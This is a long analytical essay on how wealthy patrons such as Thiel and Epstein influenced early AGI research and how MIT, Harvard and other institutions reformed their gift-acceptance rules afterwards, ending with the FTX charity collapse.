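The strongest case for a patron's influence on AI involves Thiel rather than Epstein. Thiel's gifts helped launch the Summits, Hassabis and Legg reached him through contacts from the 2010 Summit, and his investment got DeepMind started. Google then bought the company. Elon Musk has said he helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because he feared Google's control of AI after that purchase.

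Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed part of this history in February 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky wants AGI stopped, so Altman may have enjoyed giving him credit, but Altman was well placed to know why OpenAI began.

Hassabis could probably have met Thiel without the Summit, but Thiel's money would have been harder to replace. Few investors in 2010 would back a company with no product and the stated aim of building an AGI, and others may have joined because Thiel had already invested. If he had refused, DeepMind would probably have started smaller or later.

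Neural networks would have advanced without the patrons' money. Google started a research group called Google Brain in 2011. In 2012 a University of Toronto team won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network, and technology companies began competing to hire neural-network researchers. Hassabis could have found investors much more easily after that. But he might have had to promise them a product, and Google might have bought the Toronto team without also buying a company devoted to AGI.

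Thiel's money therefore probably led a well-funded company to openly try to build an AGI perhaps a few years sooner than would otherwise have happened, and it affected who ran that company. Much of this influence came from an investment, though the gifts to the institute helped bring about the introduction.

### Projects for a man interested in deception

Goertzel writes that Epstein's research suggestions did not "influence my work in any way". One of the two he remembers was that AIs should take IQ tests, and Goertzel devised his unfunded adaptation of children's tests in response.

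The two statements are hard to reconcile completely, because devising a test takes time. But Goertzel may have wanted something similar anyway, since his proposed robot toddler also used a young child as its standard. He also worried that a system stuffed with knowledge could game a test. He now thinks current language models would pass his test, though he does not regard them as AGI. At most, Epstein's enthusiasm influenced his work slightly and briefly.

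Epstein also suggested that deception was the core of all intelligence. Goertzel recalls him applying the idea to babies, who must learn that other people have minds of their own, and even to the chemical reactions that began life. Goertzel thought Epstein was stretching it too far and told him so.

In *Jeffrey Epstein's Deception Project*, Sherman pieces together Epstein's theory of deception from the released emails, where the subject comes up hundreds of times. Epstein reasoned, roughly, that animals need energy from outside themselves, that predators get it by eating other creatures, and that prey survive through camouflage, mimicry and misdirection. He concluded that living things need deception, unlike mathematics. In 2016 he told Thiel that deception was a tool "to protect or conquer free energy". He also wrote, "I want to build a computer that will lie to me", and treated a computer's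 inability to lie as a sign that it was not alive.

Camouflage and mimicry are well studied in biology, but the general claim does not follow from them. Plants take their energy from sunlight without deceiving anyone, and many organisms survive by cooperating. Bach raised a more basic problem in November 2013, when he told Epstein that they needed clear definitions and pointed out that deception could include humour, politeness and tact.

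Epstein tried to build a research community around the theory. In October 2013 he visited MIT to talk with Neil Gershenfeld, who runs MIT's Center for Bits and Atoms, about consciousness and about signalling and deception by animals. Epstein missed a follow-up meeting in December because he was ill. He also planned a dinner in New York on 14 March 2014 to discuss deception with Gershenfeld and other scientists. Sherman could not tell whether the dinner took place, but Gershenfeld told Braceras and colleagues that it was cancelled because of scheduling problems.

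Ito's fundraising followed Epstein's interests closely. According to Sherman, Epstein asked him in July 2013 how much of his daily conversation was true, and Ito replied that most of it involved some sort of deception. The next month Ito suggested Epstein as the sponsor of a centre for the study of "deceptive design" in evolutionary biology. Ito was an internet entrepreneur and investor with no background in that field, so he probably would not have offered this centre to many other donors.

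In 2018 Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, sought $1.5 million from Epstein for Caleb Harper, a Media Lab scientist known for "food computers", sealed boxes that control the climate around growing crops. The proposed research would have studied whether plants think and communicate, a question much closer to Epstein's interests than to farming. Israel Ruiz, MIT's treasurer, approved accepting a first payment of $500,000, but Epstein never made it.

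Two of Ito's other large proposals look less tailored to Epstein. Ito had long called the Media Lab's work "antidisciplinary", so the $12 million fellowship programme in "antidisciplinary science" was his own idea. A chair named after Minsky appealed to Epstein's friendship with him, but its holder would have been free to choose a subject.

Fundraisers routinely match projects to donors, and Ito may have picked from a long list whatever he thought Epstein would like. Donors' tastes would still shape what was proposed, since a project that suited nobody rich would never reach the top of the list. But Epstein funded none of the four, so they changed nobody's research. The topic of "Cryptography in Nature" came even more clearly from the patron's side. Harper already had a detailed plan when he went looking for scientists, but Aaronson did not pursue it.

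The failed proposals did take time away from research. Goertzel describes thousands of approaches to possible funders, each of which distracted him from his work. Jeffrey Flier, the former dean of Harvard Medical School, estimates that fundraising took up a fifth of his job. Researchers who depend on patrons must spend some of their best hours learning what interests rich people, even if they get no money.

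### No sign that anyone steered the results

The tobacco industry is the best-documented example of a funder steering results. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), which compares the methods of tobacco and technology companies, describes how cigarette makers paid for research that might attribute smokers' illnesses to other causes. A scientist could make a proposal more "fundable" by leaving out tobacco. The companies also lobbied politicians to cut off public money for Stanton Glantz, a prominent critic.

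Links to the tobacco industry had a large effect on what review articles concluded about passive smoking. In the medical journal JAMA, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) compared 106 reviews of whether passive smoking harms health. Of the 31 whose authors had industry links, 29 concluded that it did not, compared with 10 of the other 75. All these authors had much the same research to review, so the comparison comes close to showing the same study done with and without the money.

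Nobody has made such a comparison for AGI or longevity research, and there are probably too few studies to make one. The funders also had less reason to interfere than cigarette companies, which would lose sales if research went against them. Epstein had no product that a paper on machine reasoning could hurt, and Goertzel says that Epstein never tried to control the research or involve himself in its daily direction. Saul Kent and William Faloon had more at stake because they sold supplements, but their laboratory's best-known result, the frozen rabbit kidney, was not evidence that their vitamins worked.

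In February 2017, when Ito asked how much he could take from Epstein, MIT's lawyer, Gregory Morgan, told colleagues that a gift was too large if a reasonable person might ask whether the recipient could still exercise judgement independently of the donor. Morgan applied this test to the whole department or laboratory, and the Media Lab passed easily. Bach, judged individually, would have failed it, because Epstein had paid for his research post and was paying some of his household bills.

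Even so, Bach's published work does not seem to have followed Epstein's interests. The two men exchanged long letters about deception, but Bach's papers from those years continued his earlier research on MicroPsi and machine consciousness. As late as 2018, he thanked Epstein's foundation in a paper for its support and "discussions", according to Byline Times' *How Epstein Channelled Race Science and 'Climate Culling' Into Silicon Valley's AI Elite*. Researchers often thank funders for discussions out of politeness, so this is weak evidence of influence.

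### Would AI be different without Epstein?

In 2026 several writers made a much larger claim, that AI would not be what it is today without Jeffrey Epstein's money. The science writer Sheeva Azma, an MIT graduate, makes this claim in a blog post titled *Without financial support from Jeffrey Epstein* (Azma, 2026). She points to Epstein's friendship with Minsky, his money for the Media Lab and his gifts to Goertzel, and argues that the people who make a technology shape its priorities.

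That principle is sound, but Epstein's researchers did not make the technology. Today's chatbots are language models, neural networks that learn from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. Their main ancestors are easy to trace:

- In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, the method by which a neural network learns from its errors.
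- In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in Montreal published a neural network that predicted the next word in a sentence.
- In 2014 Bengio's group introduced attention, which lets a translation program concentrate on the relevant words of a text.
- In 2017 researchers at Google built the transformer, a network that relies on attention throughout. OpenAI used it for the first GPT model the following year.

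OpenCog works quite differently. Its designers built a shared store of concepts and the links between them that several programs could work on together, including one for logical reasoning under uncertainty. Bach's MicroPsi follows a theory by the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner, in which an agent's needs drive what it notices and does. In both systems, people planned the architecture of a mind in advance. Neither supplied the transformer, its training method or its data. Every step on the list above could have happened without OpenCog or MicroPsi.

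Minsky's work is an even less likely source of today's AI. In 1969 he and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, which proved that the simplest neural networks could not do certain tasks and helped turn researchers away from neural networks. The 2002 conference that Epstein paid for promoted combining many methods of representing knowledge. If Epstein's money had any effect on AI methods, it helped a rival to the neural networks that now dominate the field.

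Hinton and Bengio's work on neural networks was also out of fashion in the early 2000s. They relied on university posts, public grants and, from 2004, a programme of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which governments largely fund. Unfashionable AI research could therefore continue without patrons like Thiel or Epstein if its researchers had professorships.

Byline Times makes the broadest version of the claim, that Epstein "helped architect" the worldview of Silicon Valley's AI elite. Some of its evidence is wrong. It dates the founding of the World Transhumanist Association to 2009, eleven years late, and says Epstein gave the association $120,000 in 2011. That figure appears to be the sum of the $20,000 he gave that year and the $100,000 New Mexico fellowship of 2001. It also says Epstein financed Bostrom, but the only payment it names is this gift to the association, which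 Bostrom had co-founded.

Byline Times relies heavily on the July 2016 emails between Bach and Epstein. But Bach wrote most of the passages it quotes, so they cannot show that he learnt his ideas from Epstein. The article also credits Bach with influencing "liquid" neural systems, which Ramin Hasani, Mathias Lechner and their colleagues developed from studies of a worm's nervous system.

Epstein's best claim to have influenced AI concerns the term "artificial general intelligence". He supported Goertzel in 2001 and 2002, around the time Goertzel was preparing the book that helped popularise the term, which Legg had suggested to him. Companies now competing to build AGI use the term, but Goertzel might well have finished the book with someone else's money, and without the term the companies would have found another name.

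### Gebru and Torres on where the aim came from

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a more serious argument about money and ideas. Gebru led work on AI ethics at Google until 2020, and Torres once wrote in support of some of the views they now criticise. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), published in the journal First Monday, Gebru and Torres ask why so many people treat building an AGI as an obvious goal. They answer that the goal came from a family of transhumanist ideologies with rich backers.

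They first argue that engineers can test a system built for a particular job, but nobody has defined AGI well enough to test whether it is safe. They conclude that something other than ordinary engineering must explain its appeal. Supporters of AGI reply that the concept is becoming more precise. In 2023, Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed ranking systems by how well they perform and across how wide a range of tasks. That makes progress easier to measure, but it doesn't tell an engineer how to check every use of a system meant to do everything.

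Gebru and Torres use the acronym TESCREAL for seven ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority. They argue that the seven share members, origins and a hope that technology will produce superior beings who spread through space. In 2023, James Hughes, a former head of the World Transhumanist Association, and Eli Sennesh called an earlier version of this argument a conspiracy theory that ignored left-wing transhumanists and treated quarrelling groups as one movement.

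These movements had members in common. The Atkinses met on an Extropian mailing list and funded a singularitarian institute. Its founder went on to start the rationalist movement, and its largest supporter became a funder associated with effective altruism. Goertzel has published a cosmist manifesto. But people in these circles had different aims. Thiel wanted faster technology and eventually compared Yudkowsky to the Antichrist. Gebru and Torres argue that the optimists and the pessimists still share the belief that AGI will decide humanity's future. They are right, but this means the ideologies they group together explain why people take AGI seriously better than they explain why people build it.

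Gebru and Torres's most contested claim is that these ideas descend from eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, also led the British Eugenics Society. They cite Bostrom's 2002 worry that less intellectual people might outbreed others, and a 1996 email in which he used a racial slur and claimed that white people were more intelligent than Black people. Bostrom apologised in 2023 and said the email did not represent his views then or now. Asked whether he supported eugenics, he wrote, "No, not as the term is commonly understood." Transhumanists generally reply, as Bryan Bishop does, that free choice separates their aims from forced eugenics.

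Some early transhumanists held eugenic views, as Gebru and Torres document well. This history doesn't show whether an engineer at DeepMind or OpenAI works on AGI because of those views.

The claim about money is easier to test. Gebru and Torres point out that believers financed the first AGI companies when others would not, and Thiel's and Tallinn's investments in DeepMind support this. The usual objection is that Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which wanted products and customers, later put in far more money. Both can be true, because patrons and believing investors took the early risk and the large companies paid once the results looked commercial.

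The aim is also older than the patrons. In 1955 Minsky, John McCarthy and two colleagues proposed the summer workshop that gave AI its name, on the conjecture that a machine could be made to simulate every feature of intelligence. Most of the field later gave up on that aim because its funders wanted narrower results. The patrons of the 2000s sustained a group that still pursued it, and one of its members co-founded DeepMind.

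Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should drop AGI and build testable systems with defined tasks. They think that belief in superhuman machines distracts people from harm that AI already does. MIRI also wants work on AGI to stop, but because it thinks that superhuman machines could kill everyone.

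## How universities rewrote their rules on gifts

Three MIT vice-presidents had no written rule to apply when they decided in June 2013 to keep Epstein's $100,000 gift. MIT's "Principles of MIT Gift Acceptance" was one page long and did not mention controversial donors. A Gift Policy Committee had existed since 2007, but Braceras and colleagues found that it met irregularly, usually did not review individual gifts and never considered Epstein's.

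### Seven years of drafts

MIT tried several times to write a rule on controversial donors. In 2012, the year of Epstein's two test gifts, the Gift Policy Committee considered a draft that would have required MIT to weigh how the public might see a donor. A 2013 draft called for extensive checks on who controversial donors were and where their money came from, but included no criteria for refusing them. The committee considered a similar draft in 2014. In 2018 MIT's senior managers discussed checking whether a donor's criminal record endangered its reputation, and in February 2019 they discussed donors who use gifts to improve their own reputations. MIT adopted none of these ideas. Gregory Morgan, the general counsel who had helped approve Epstein's gifts, told the investigators that the committee's members could never agree.

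MIT did make two smaller changes. In July 2015 it moved responsibility for accepting gifts from the head of fundraising, who had an interest in accepting them, to the treasurer's office. But the treasurer was Israel Ruiz, who had already approved the arrangement with Epstein. By 2017 MIT staff were also helping to vet proposals for donor-funded programmes of $5 million or more. None of Epstein's gifts to MIT came near that size, so this check would not have applied to them.

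Few records exist of the informal decisions. Ruiz, Morgan and Jeffrey Newton, the head of fundraising, made the 2013 decision together, but those involved later disagreed about whether they had met in person or talked by phone. Ruiz said he had second thoughts over the 2014 winter break and raised Epstein's gifts at the senior managers' retreat on 13 January 2015. There is no record of this in the agenda or the notes. That April, MIT's president, Rafael Reif, wrote "Epstein – Joi Ito" on his copy of a meeting agenda, but could not tell the investigators why.

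### The Suri and Fisher committees

On 31 October 2019 Reif announced two new committees, more protection for whistleblowers and a donation to a charity for survivors of sexual abuse, according to The Tech's *Reif announces new reforms in response to community reaction to Epstein funding* (2019). MIT set up an Interim Gift Acceptance Committee that same year and began vetting gifts before the two committees had finished their work. A gift acceptance committee is a standing body that decides whether an institution takes a proposed gift.

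Reif later explained in *Future of gift acceptance* that the interim committee consisted of the provost (MIT's chief academic officer), the vice-president for research and the treasurer. Ruiz was still treasurer when MIT created the committee. In January 2020, The Tech (2020) reported Reif's assurance that MIT would review all relevant information before taking any reasonably significant gift, a phrase that set no specific amount.

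The economist Tavneet Suri chaired the committee on principles, and the physicist Peter Fisher chaired the one on process. MIT told Fisher's committee to use Epstein's gifts as a case study. Suri's committee held 15 campus conversations and collected 17 short papers from departments and laboratories, and a student committee worked alongside it.

The two chairs explained the result in a faculty newsletter in autumn 2020. Fisher and Suri, in *The Ad Hoc Committees on Principles and Processes*, describe a set of questions that works like a traffic light:

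1. Most gifts raise no difficulty and get a green light.
2. The red-light questions cover national security, the law, academic freedom, and political, civil and human rights. A gift that fails any of them should stop, although its supporters can appeal.
3. The yellow-light questions cover MIT's reputation, its ability to promote its values, and its teaching and research. A gift that fails one goes to a committee for discussion.
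4. The committee records its recommendation and reasons, so that later members can treat the case as a precedent.

Fisher and Suri consider both kinds of question equally important. They put a question in the yellow group when nobody could draw a clear line. The precedents would have helped MIT between 2013 and 2018, when Ito kept asking how much he could take from Epstein and administrators answered from memory.

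Fisher's committee also wanted many more people involved in the decisions. It proposed a new 18-member committee, half of them professors and the rest students, administrators and a postdoctoral researcher. Fisher's group worried that students might unsettle donors, but decided that alumni, who give much of the money, might like having them there. It also wanted the new committee to respond to complaints about past gifts. Both ad hoc committees submitted final reports in January 2021, according to The Tech's *Ad hoc faculty committees formed in response to MIT's Epstein ties*, and Reif appointed another group to advise him on what to do with them.

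### The six-month trial and the permanent committee

In May 2021 Reif began a six-month trial. He added two professors, Fisher and the neuroscientist Li-Huei Tsai, to the interim committee and greatly lowered the gift size that triggered an automatic review. Senior staff from fundraising, gift records and the alumni association formed a Review Group to check smaller gifts. Both groups used the questions from Suri's committee.

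The committee reviewed about 150 gifts, and the staff Review Group reviewed nearly 600, or about four-fifths of the total. Committee members said the professors had improved their discussions, and they thought the size limit could go back up as long as staff kept examining the smaller gifts. Reif agreed, and in 2022 he made the committee permanent. He did not say how many gifts either group had turned down, so the trial does not show how strict they were.

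The permanent committee is much smaller than the one Fisher's committee had proposed.

| | Proposal of 2020 | Committee today |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 18 | 6 |
| Professors | 9 | 2 |
| Who picks the professors | Faculty governance | The provost, after consulting the faculty chair |
| Students and postdoctoral researchers | Yes | None |
| Chair | Provost | Provost |
| Written record of decisions | Yes | Yes |

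MIT lists the other members as the treasurer, the vice-president for research and the vice provost for international activities. The head of fundraising and the general counsel advise them. The committee usually meets once a month. It advises the provost, so a determined provost could probably overrule the professors.

### What MIT's public rules allow

MIT's *General Gift Acceptance Principles* let MIT turn down a gift that would harm its reputation, was acquired through unlawful activities, or does not fit its needs. MIT also keeps sole authority over hiring. Donors may ask MIT to withhold their names from the public, but the staff who administer a gift must know who gave it.

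MIT's *Frequently Asked Questions* also cover gifts from donors MIT cannot identify. If MIT still cannot identify the donor after a year of trying, it puts the money in an unrestricted fund. If it later learns who the donor is, it then decides whether to keep the gift. Donors need written consent to use MIT's name, and MIT may remove a donor's name from a building or post if the association could seriously damage MIT's reputation.

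The gift sizes that trigger a review are not public. Reif's letter contains no dollar figures, and MIT restricts its full Gift Policy Guide to people with an MIT login. The trial figures allow a rough guess. Reif signed about 500 thank-you letters to donors a year, including one to Epstein for his first $50,000. During the trial, reviewers handled about 750 gifts in six months, a rate of 1,500 a year. If the letters went to the biggest donors, a $50,000 gift would fall well within those 1,500. But the committee saw only about 300 gifts a year, even at the lower limit, so staff would probably review a $50,000 gift.

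That guess could be wrong if MIT chose which donors to thank by something other than the size of their gifts. Keeping the figures private makes it harder for donors to give just below the limit, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether gifts the size of Epstein's get any review.

### Harvard's recommendations and its guide

Harvard had refused Epstein after his conviction, so its lawyers concentrated on why the refusal had worked so badly. Diane Lopez, the general counsel, made her recommendations in the letter that Bacow published in May 2020:

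- Harvard should formally tell its fundraisers, and any professor whom the donor has supported, when it bars a donor. It should tell them whether the ban is permanent and what contact remains acceptable.
- The Gift Policy Committee should review a wider range of gifts and explain its criteria to professors and staff.
- Harvard should adopt a policy on barred donors who encourage other people to give.
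- The Faculty of Arts and Sciences should require visiting fellows to disclose conflicts of interest, and have someone independent review unqualified candidates.

Harvard had already made its schools' fundraisers report to a central vice-president. It also found $200,937 of Epstein's money unspent and divided it between two charities for victims of trafficking and sexual assault.

Harvard then issued a six-page gift policy guide. The Harvard Crimson noted that the university published it through a one-word link halfway through a Harvard Gazette article, *The changing ecosystem of philanthropy* (2020), and student groups wrote to administrators asking for more openness. In the article, an interview, Alan Garber, then provost and now president, described the policy as "a process, not a set of rules". He argued that each controversial gift is different, so a committee is needed to apply general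 principles. His argument is reasonable, but outsiders will find it hard to hold Harvard to a process without firm rules.

Harvard's gift guide contains some firm rules. Harvard will not ask for gifts from people who have a relative applying for admission, and if they offer, it tells them not to give. Harvard Magazine's *New Harvard gift policy and more* (2020) reports that Harvard will not accept a gift anonymously if it would refuse it publicly. In 2013, MIT's vice-presidents did the opposite and kept Epstein's money on condition that it stayed secret.

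Harvard does not let donors choose who fills the professorships they fund. The rule restates an old principle, but universities do break it. Inside Philanthropy's *Progress or Window Dressing?* cites a $50 million gift to Saint Louis University whose original terms gave the donor a say in choosing the director of a research centre.

The guide also lets Harvard remove a donor's name if he does not pay what he promised, or if his actions were "so outside the bounds of acceptable conduct" that keeping the name harms the university. Harvard will ordinarily judge the conduct by the norms at the time of the gift. That clause mainly protects the names of long-dead donors, including slave owners, whose conduct many of their contemporaries accepted. If Harvard had named the Program for Evolutionary Dynamics after Epstein in 2003, the clause would not have protected his name, because abusing children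 was unacceptable then too. MIT's public rules on names have no clause about norms at the time of the gift.

### Brown, Yale and the fundraisers' association

Brown University announced a new policy in October 2019, after students protested against Warren Kanders, an alumnus whose company had sold tear gas that US border agents used on asylum seekers. Under the policy, Brown refuses money that the donor acquired illegally, or whose purpose or source could damage the university or conflict with its values. The policy also repeats the principle, which Derek Bok had defended at Harvard forty years earlier, that accepting a gift does not mean endorsing the donor. Brown does not announce a gift of $1 million or more until its governing body has approved it. Epstein's $6.5 million gift to Harvard would have needed that approval, but his gifts to MIT, each under $1 million, would not have.

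In 2021 the historian Beverly Gage resigned as director of Yale's Grand Strategy programme, saying the university had not protected her from donors who wanted a say in it. A committee then recommended several ways for professors to object to a gift, including an anonymous hotline and a panel of at least three faculty members with expertise in the field. Yale Daily News' *Salovey promises to clarify donorship protocols* reports these proposals and a promise by Yale's president, Peter Salovey, to make the procedures clearer. Such a hotline could have helped the Media Lab's staff, who complained about Epstein to Ito, the man who had invited him.

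American universities have no common rulebook on gifts. The Council for Advancement and Support of Education (CASE), the professional association for university fundraisers, publishes voluntary principles under which members should pursue only gifts that fit or advance their institution's mission. According to Times Higher Education's *Epstein's Bard donations spotlight perils of college fundraising*, a CASE officer said that most institutions have a gift acceptance policy. In the same article, Don Heider of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University advises universities to think their policy through before a difficult donor appears. MIT considered a policy for seven years beforehand but did not adopt one.

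CASE's Linda Durant told GBH (2019) that most anonymous donors, unlike Epstein, do not want recognition. Universities wrote their anonymity rules for such donors, but in 2013 MIT applied one to Epstein, who was already paying publicists.

### Epstein's gifts under today's rules

The results below are the likely outcomes if Epstein's gifts went through today's procedures and reviewers knew only what was public about him at the time.

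| Gift | Who would review it today | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Two of $50,000 for Seth Lloyd, 2012 | MIT's staff Review Group | Stopped if staff search the name |
| Unsolicited $100,000 for Ito, 2013 | Review Group, then the committee | Probably stopped by the committee |
| $300,000 for Joscha Bach, 2013–2014 | Review Group, then the committee | Stopped because of the donor, not because of the hiring |
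| Money paid to Bach directly | Nobody who reviews gifts | Slips through |
| $5 million from Leon Black, 2014 | The committee | Probably accepted |
| $6.5 million to Harvard, 2003 | Harvard's Gift Policy Committee | Accepted |

MIT's fundraising staff knew of Epstein's record before his second gift to Lloyd, but they only added a note to the donor database about his "numerous legal troubles". The Review Group can now send such a case to a committee, so a gift like the second should now be stopped. Whether the first would be stopped depends on whether staff searched Epstein's name before banking the cheque, and whether the gift was big enough for them to look at.

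It is less clear which question the gift would fail. MIT's published rules don't bar gifts from convicted criminals. Taking the money would have been legal, and in 2012 nobody had shown that Epstein earned it through crime. A reviewer could argue that paying for sex with a minor violates human rights and deserves a red light. More likely, the gift would get a yellow light over MIT's reputation, and six people would have to discuss it.

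MIT's staff warned about the unsolicited $100,000 gift in 2013, but Newton yielded to Ito. Today a committee that includes two professors would review the case and have to record its reasons. That would make a private compromise harder and remove any later doubt about whether a meeting had taken place.

But the three vice-presidents' former offices are all still represented on the committee, with the treasurer as a member and the general counsel and head of fundraising as advisers. The committee may also ask the person raising the money to join the discussion, so someone in Ito's position could still make the case for a gift. MIT's published rules do not prohibit making secrecy a condition of a gift, as MIT did with Epstein. Harvard's rule on anonymous gifts would have prohibited that compromise. MIT would very probably refuse Epstein now, but largely because people there remember what happened.

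The committee would stop these three gifts because of who gave them. A donor with a clean record could still do what Epstein did when he introduced Bach to the Media Lab and offered to pay for him. MIT's sole right to hire would not prevent this, since the Media Lab exercised that right when it hired Bach. Reviewers could treat such a case as a threat to academic freedom if they knew the donor had introduced the candidate, but they could easily miss this if they saw only a cheque with a researcher's name on it.

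No gift committee would have seen the money Epstein sent to Bach personally or the $60,000 Lloyd put in his own bank account. Braceras and colleagues thought Lloyd may have broken MIT's existing policies by doing so, which suggests that another rule about gifts to MIT would not have stopped him.

Axios' *MIT investigation reveals Epstein-related loophole* (2020) warned on the day the MIT report came out that Ito's 2013 idea of swapping donations with someone else's foundation offered an easy way around any new policy. Axios also argues that nothing proves Black's $5 million, for which Epstein claimed credit, was unrelated to Epstein. This reverses the burden of proof, although the investigators could not reach Black's representatives.

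Axios is right about the weakness, though. In a swap, the donor's foundation gives MIT money and Epstein repays the foundation by supporting one of its causes. Checking the money's source would reveal this only if the donor admitted it or the investigators could see his accounts. In an ordinary brokered gift, the donor gives his own money after a friend recommends a scientist, so there is nothing to uncover. Black was a respected financier in 2014, and a committee that looked him up would have had little reason to refuse his gift.

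Harvard is better prepared for brokered gifts because Lopez identified the problem, and professors should now hear formally that a donor is barred. But Garber and his head of fundraising, Brian Lee, mentioned no rule on such gifts when they presented the guide. Asking on the gift form who introduced the donor would catch some of these cases, because a professor would have to lie to hide the broker.

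Epstein had no criminal record in 2003, so a check by Harvard would not have found one. The harder case is the $736,000 that, according to Inside Philanthropy, Harvard took after Florida charged him but before he pleaded guilty. Both universities can refuse a gift to protect their reputation without waiting for a conviction. Whether they would do so depends on how seriously a committee takes an unproven charge against a generous donor, and in 2006 Harvard did not take the charge seriously enough.

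Gift rules also do little to control access to campus. Epstein could have made most of his visits to MIT and Harvard without giving either university a dollar. Fisher and Suri recommended a separate committee for "engagements", meaning partnerships and other dealings that are not gifts, but a donor's informal visit to a professor would probably not count as an engagement.

### New inquiries since late 2025

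After Congress released a batch of Epstein's emails, Harvard opened a new review on 18 November 2025 of people at the university who appeared in them. It widened the review to cover donors and more professors on 11 February 2026, less than two weeks after the Justice Department published its three million pages. Lawrence Summers, the former Harvard president, had said in November that he was deeply ashamed of having kept in touch with Epstein. On 25 February he announced that he would resign his teaching posts at the end of the academic year. Martin Nowak's second leave began the next day.

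The House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) published Jamie Raskin's letter to Harvard on 17 June. He called Harvard's earlier inquiries failures and wrote that at least 17 of its professors had regularly sought or agreed to meetings with Epstein, or had received money or fundraising help from him. He asked Harvard to provide, by 1 July, records going back to 1998, including everything on gifts from Epstein and associates such as Black, and any complaints from staff or students. He could not subpoena the records because his party was in the minority on the committee.

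Some of Raskin's newest evidence concerns admissions. In 2010 Epstein told the physicist Lisa Randall about someone who was thinking of applying for a doctorate. She replied that she was not on the admissions committee but could talk to someone, though she doubted that they could "bend things much". In 2014 Epstein drafted a recommendation letter in Summers's name for a woman Epstein knew and sent it to Summers. Raskin does not say whether Summers used it, and he concedes that the extent of Epstein's involvement in admissions "remains elusive".

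Harvard's 2020 rule on applicants covers donors with a relative applying, so it would not have applied to either case. Neither woman was related to Epstein, and by 2010 he was no longer a donor because Harvard had banned his gifts, though he still had friends on the faculty who would answer his emails.

The files have also raised questions about MIT that the 2020 investigation did not try to answer, because it covered off-campus meetings only if they concerned donations or visits to MIT. The Tech reports that in 2014 Linda Stone, with Ito copied in, recommended an undergraduate to Epstein, and that the two appear to have met several times up to 2018. The neuroscientist Ed Boyden accepted an invitation in 2013 to visit Epstein's New Mexico ranch. He had told the 2020 investigators that he remembered at least five off-campus visits to Epstein to discuss research and possible funding, and has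 said he regrets the meetings. None of Epstein's ten gifts to MIT went to Boyden, so a committee reviewing gifts would have had no reason to ask about him.

### Whether vetting can withstand the need for money

Jim Langley, who raised money for universities for 30 years and now advises them, told WYSO (2026) that Epstein exploited a human weakness. He described a researcher who gets little attention until a powerful man suddenly befriends him and offers money and introductions to other donors. Goertzel's account of 2001 closely matches this. A committee usually hears about a gift only after such a friendship has formed, when refusing means disappointing a colleague who has spent months pursuing it. MIT now asks everyone involved in talks about a gift to consider Suri's questions. This would help earlier in the process, but it relies on people questioning their own potential donors honestly.

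Vetting also misses promised gifts that never arrive, because no committee reviews them. Fortune (2026) cites the New York Times' finding that Epstein rarely delivered the money he promised for research and other purposes. MIT would have done better to decide in 2013 whether anybody should be courting Epstein at all, and a clear refusal would have covered his promises too.

Brian Herman, a former vice-president for research at the University of Minnesota, told Fortune that there is "a tremendous drive to acquire money" for staff and their work, but that universities can still raise it ethically. The drive has probably grown since MIT and Harvard wrote their rules. Fisher and Suri noted in 2020 that the federal share of MIT's support was falling. In April 2025 the Trump administration froze more than $2 billion in research funding for Harvard, and that summer Congress raised the tax on the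 richest universities' investment income from 1.4% to as much as 8%.

Rich universities can easily refuse gifts as small as those Epstein made to MIT. A university with a deficit would find it much harder to refuse $100 million from a disgraced donor, and a poorer college may find a far smaller gift just as hard to refuse. Leon Botstein, the president of Bard College, has said that he met Epstein to raise funds.

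Soon after MIT published its findings, three Harvard graduate students, Mer, Sabhikhi and Yepes, criticized the university more sharply in *Please Don't Make the Same Mistakes as MIT's Epstein Review*. They wrote that MIT acted only when The New Yorker exposed it, although Media Lab staff had complained for years. They wanted universities to publish any fundraising quotas for professors and the consequences of missing them, because a professor whose job depends on raising money will find reasons to accept it. They also objected that MIT's investigators had concluded the administrators acted in good faith.

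They were a little unfair about the timing, because the Media Lab had turned down Epstein's last gift seven months before the article. But the refusal supports their larger point, because junior staff pressed for it. In 2022 Reif said the new committee would propose a way for students and postdoctoral researchers to take part. The committee currently has no seats for them or for the administrative staff who warned about Epstein.

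## Charities without a donor-vetting office: FTX and after

MIT's gift committee can call on fundraisers, lawyers and a records office. The charities that handled much of the money for AGI, longevity research and AI safety had nothing comparable, and the person who knew the donor often also ran the research. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried became one of the largest funders of work on AI safety and the long-term future. His companies went bankrupt that November, and many of the charities he had funded had to pay the money back.

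### Why the money went through small charities

Many researchers in these fields worked alone or in groups too new to have charitable status, so they needed a fiscal sponsor to take donations for them. The Singularity Institute and Humanity+ did this with some of Epstein's payments for Goertzel's work. The arrangement saves the project a lot of paperwork, but the sponsor is the legal recipient and is responsible for a gift that someone else requested.

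Effective Ventures, the largest sponsor in the effective altruism movement, began in 2011 as a home for two projects. It consists of a British and an American charity, which by November 2022 housed about a dozen projects with a combined budget of over $100 million. Zach Robinson, who took over the American charity in January 2023, writes in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024) that its management had grown little over those years.

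Neither charity had a chief executive. The only in-house lawyer had started in July 2022 and worked on the British projects. A policy on checking donors existed, but Robinson could not tell how much effort anyone had put into it.

The charities also had weak control over their reserves. In 2022 some projects spent money that Bankman-Fried's foundation had promised but not yet paid, so they were in effect spending Effective Ventures' unassigned general funds. Effective Ventures had no plan for a project that ran out of money.

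Two of its trustees also worked with the donor. Nick Beckstead was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and the philosopher William MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to the foundation's main fund.

### The Future Fund

FTX was an exchange where customers bought, sold and stored cryptocurrency. Bankman-Fried also owned Alameda Research, a trading firm. In late February 2022 the FTX Foundation launched the Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and said it would give away at least $100 million that year.

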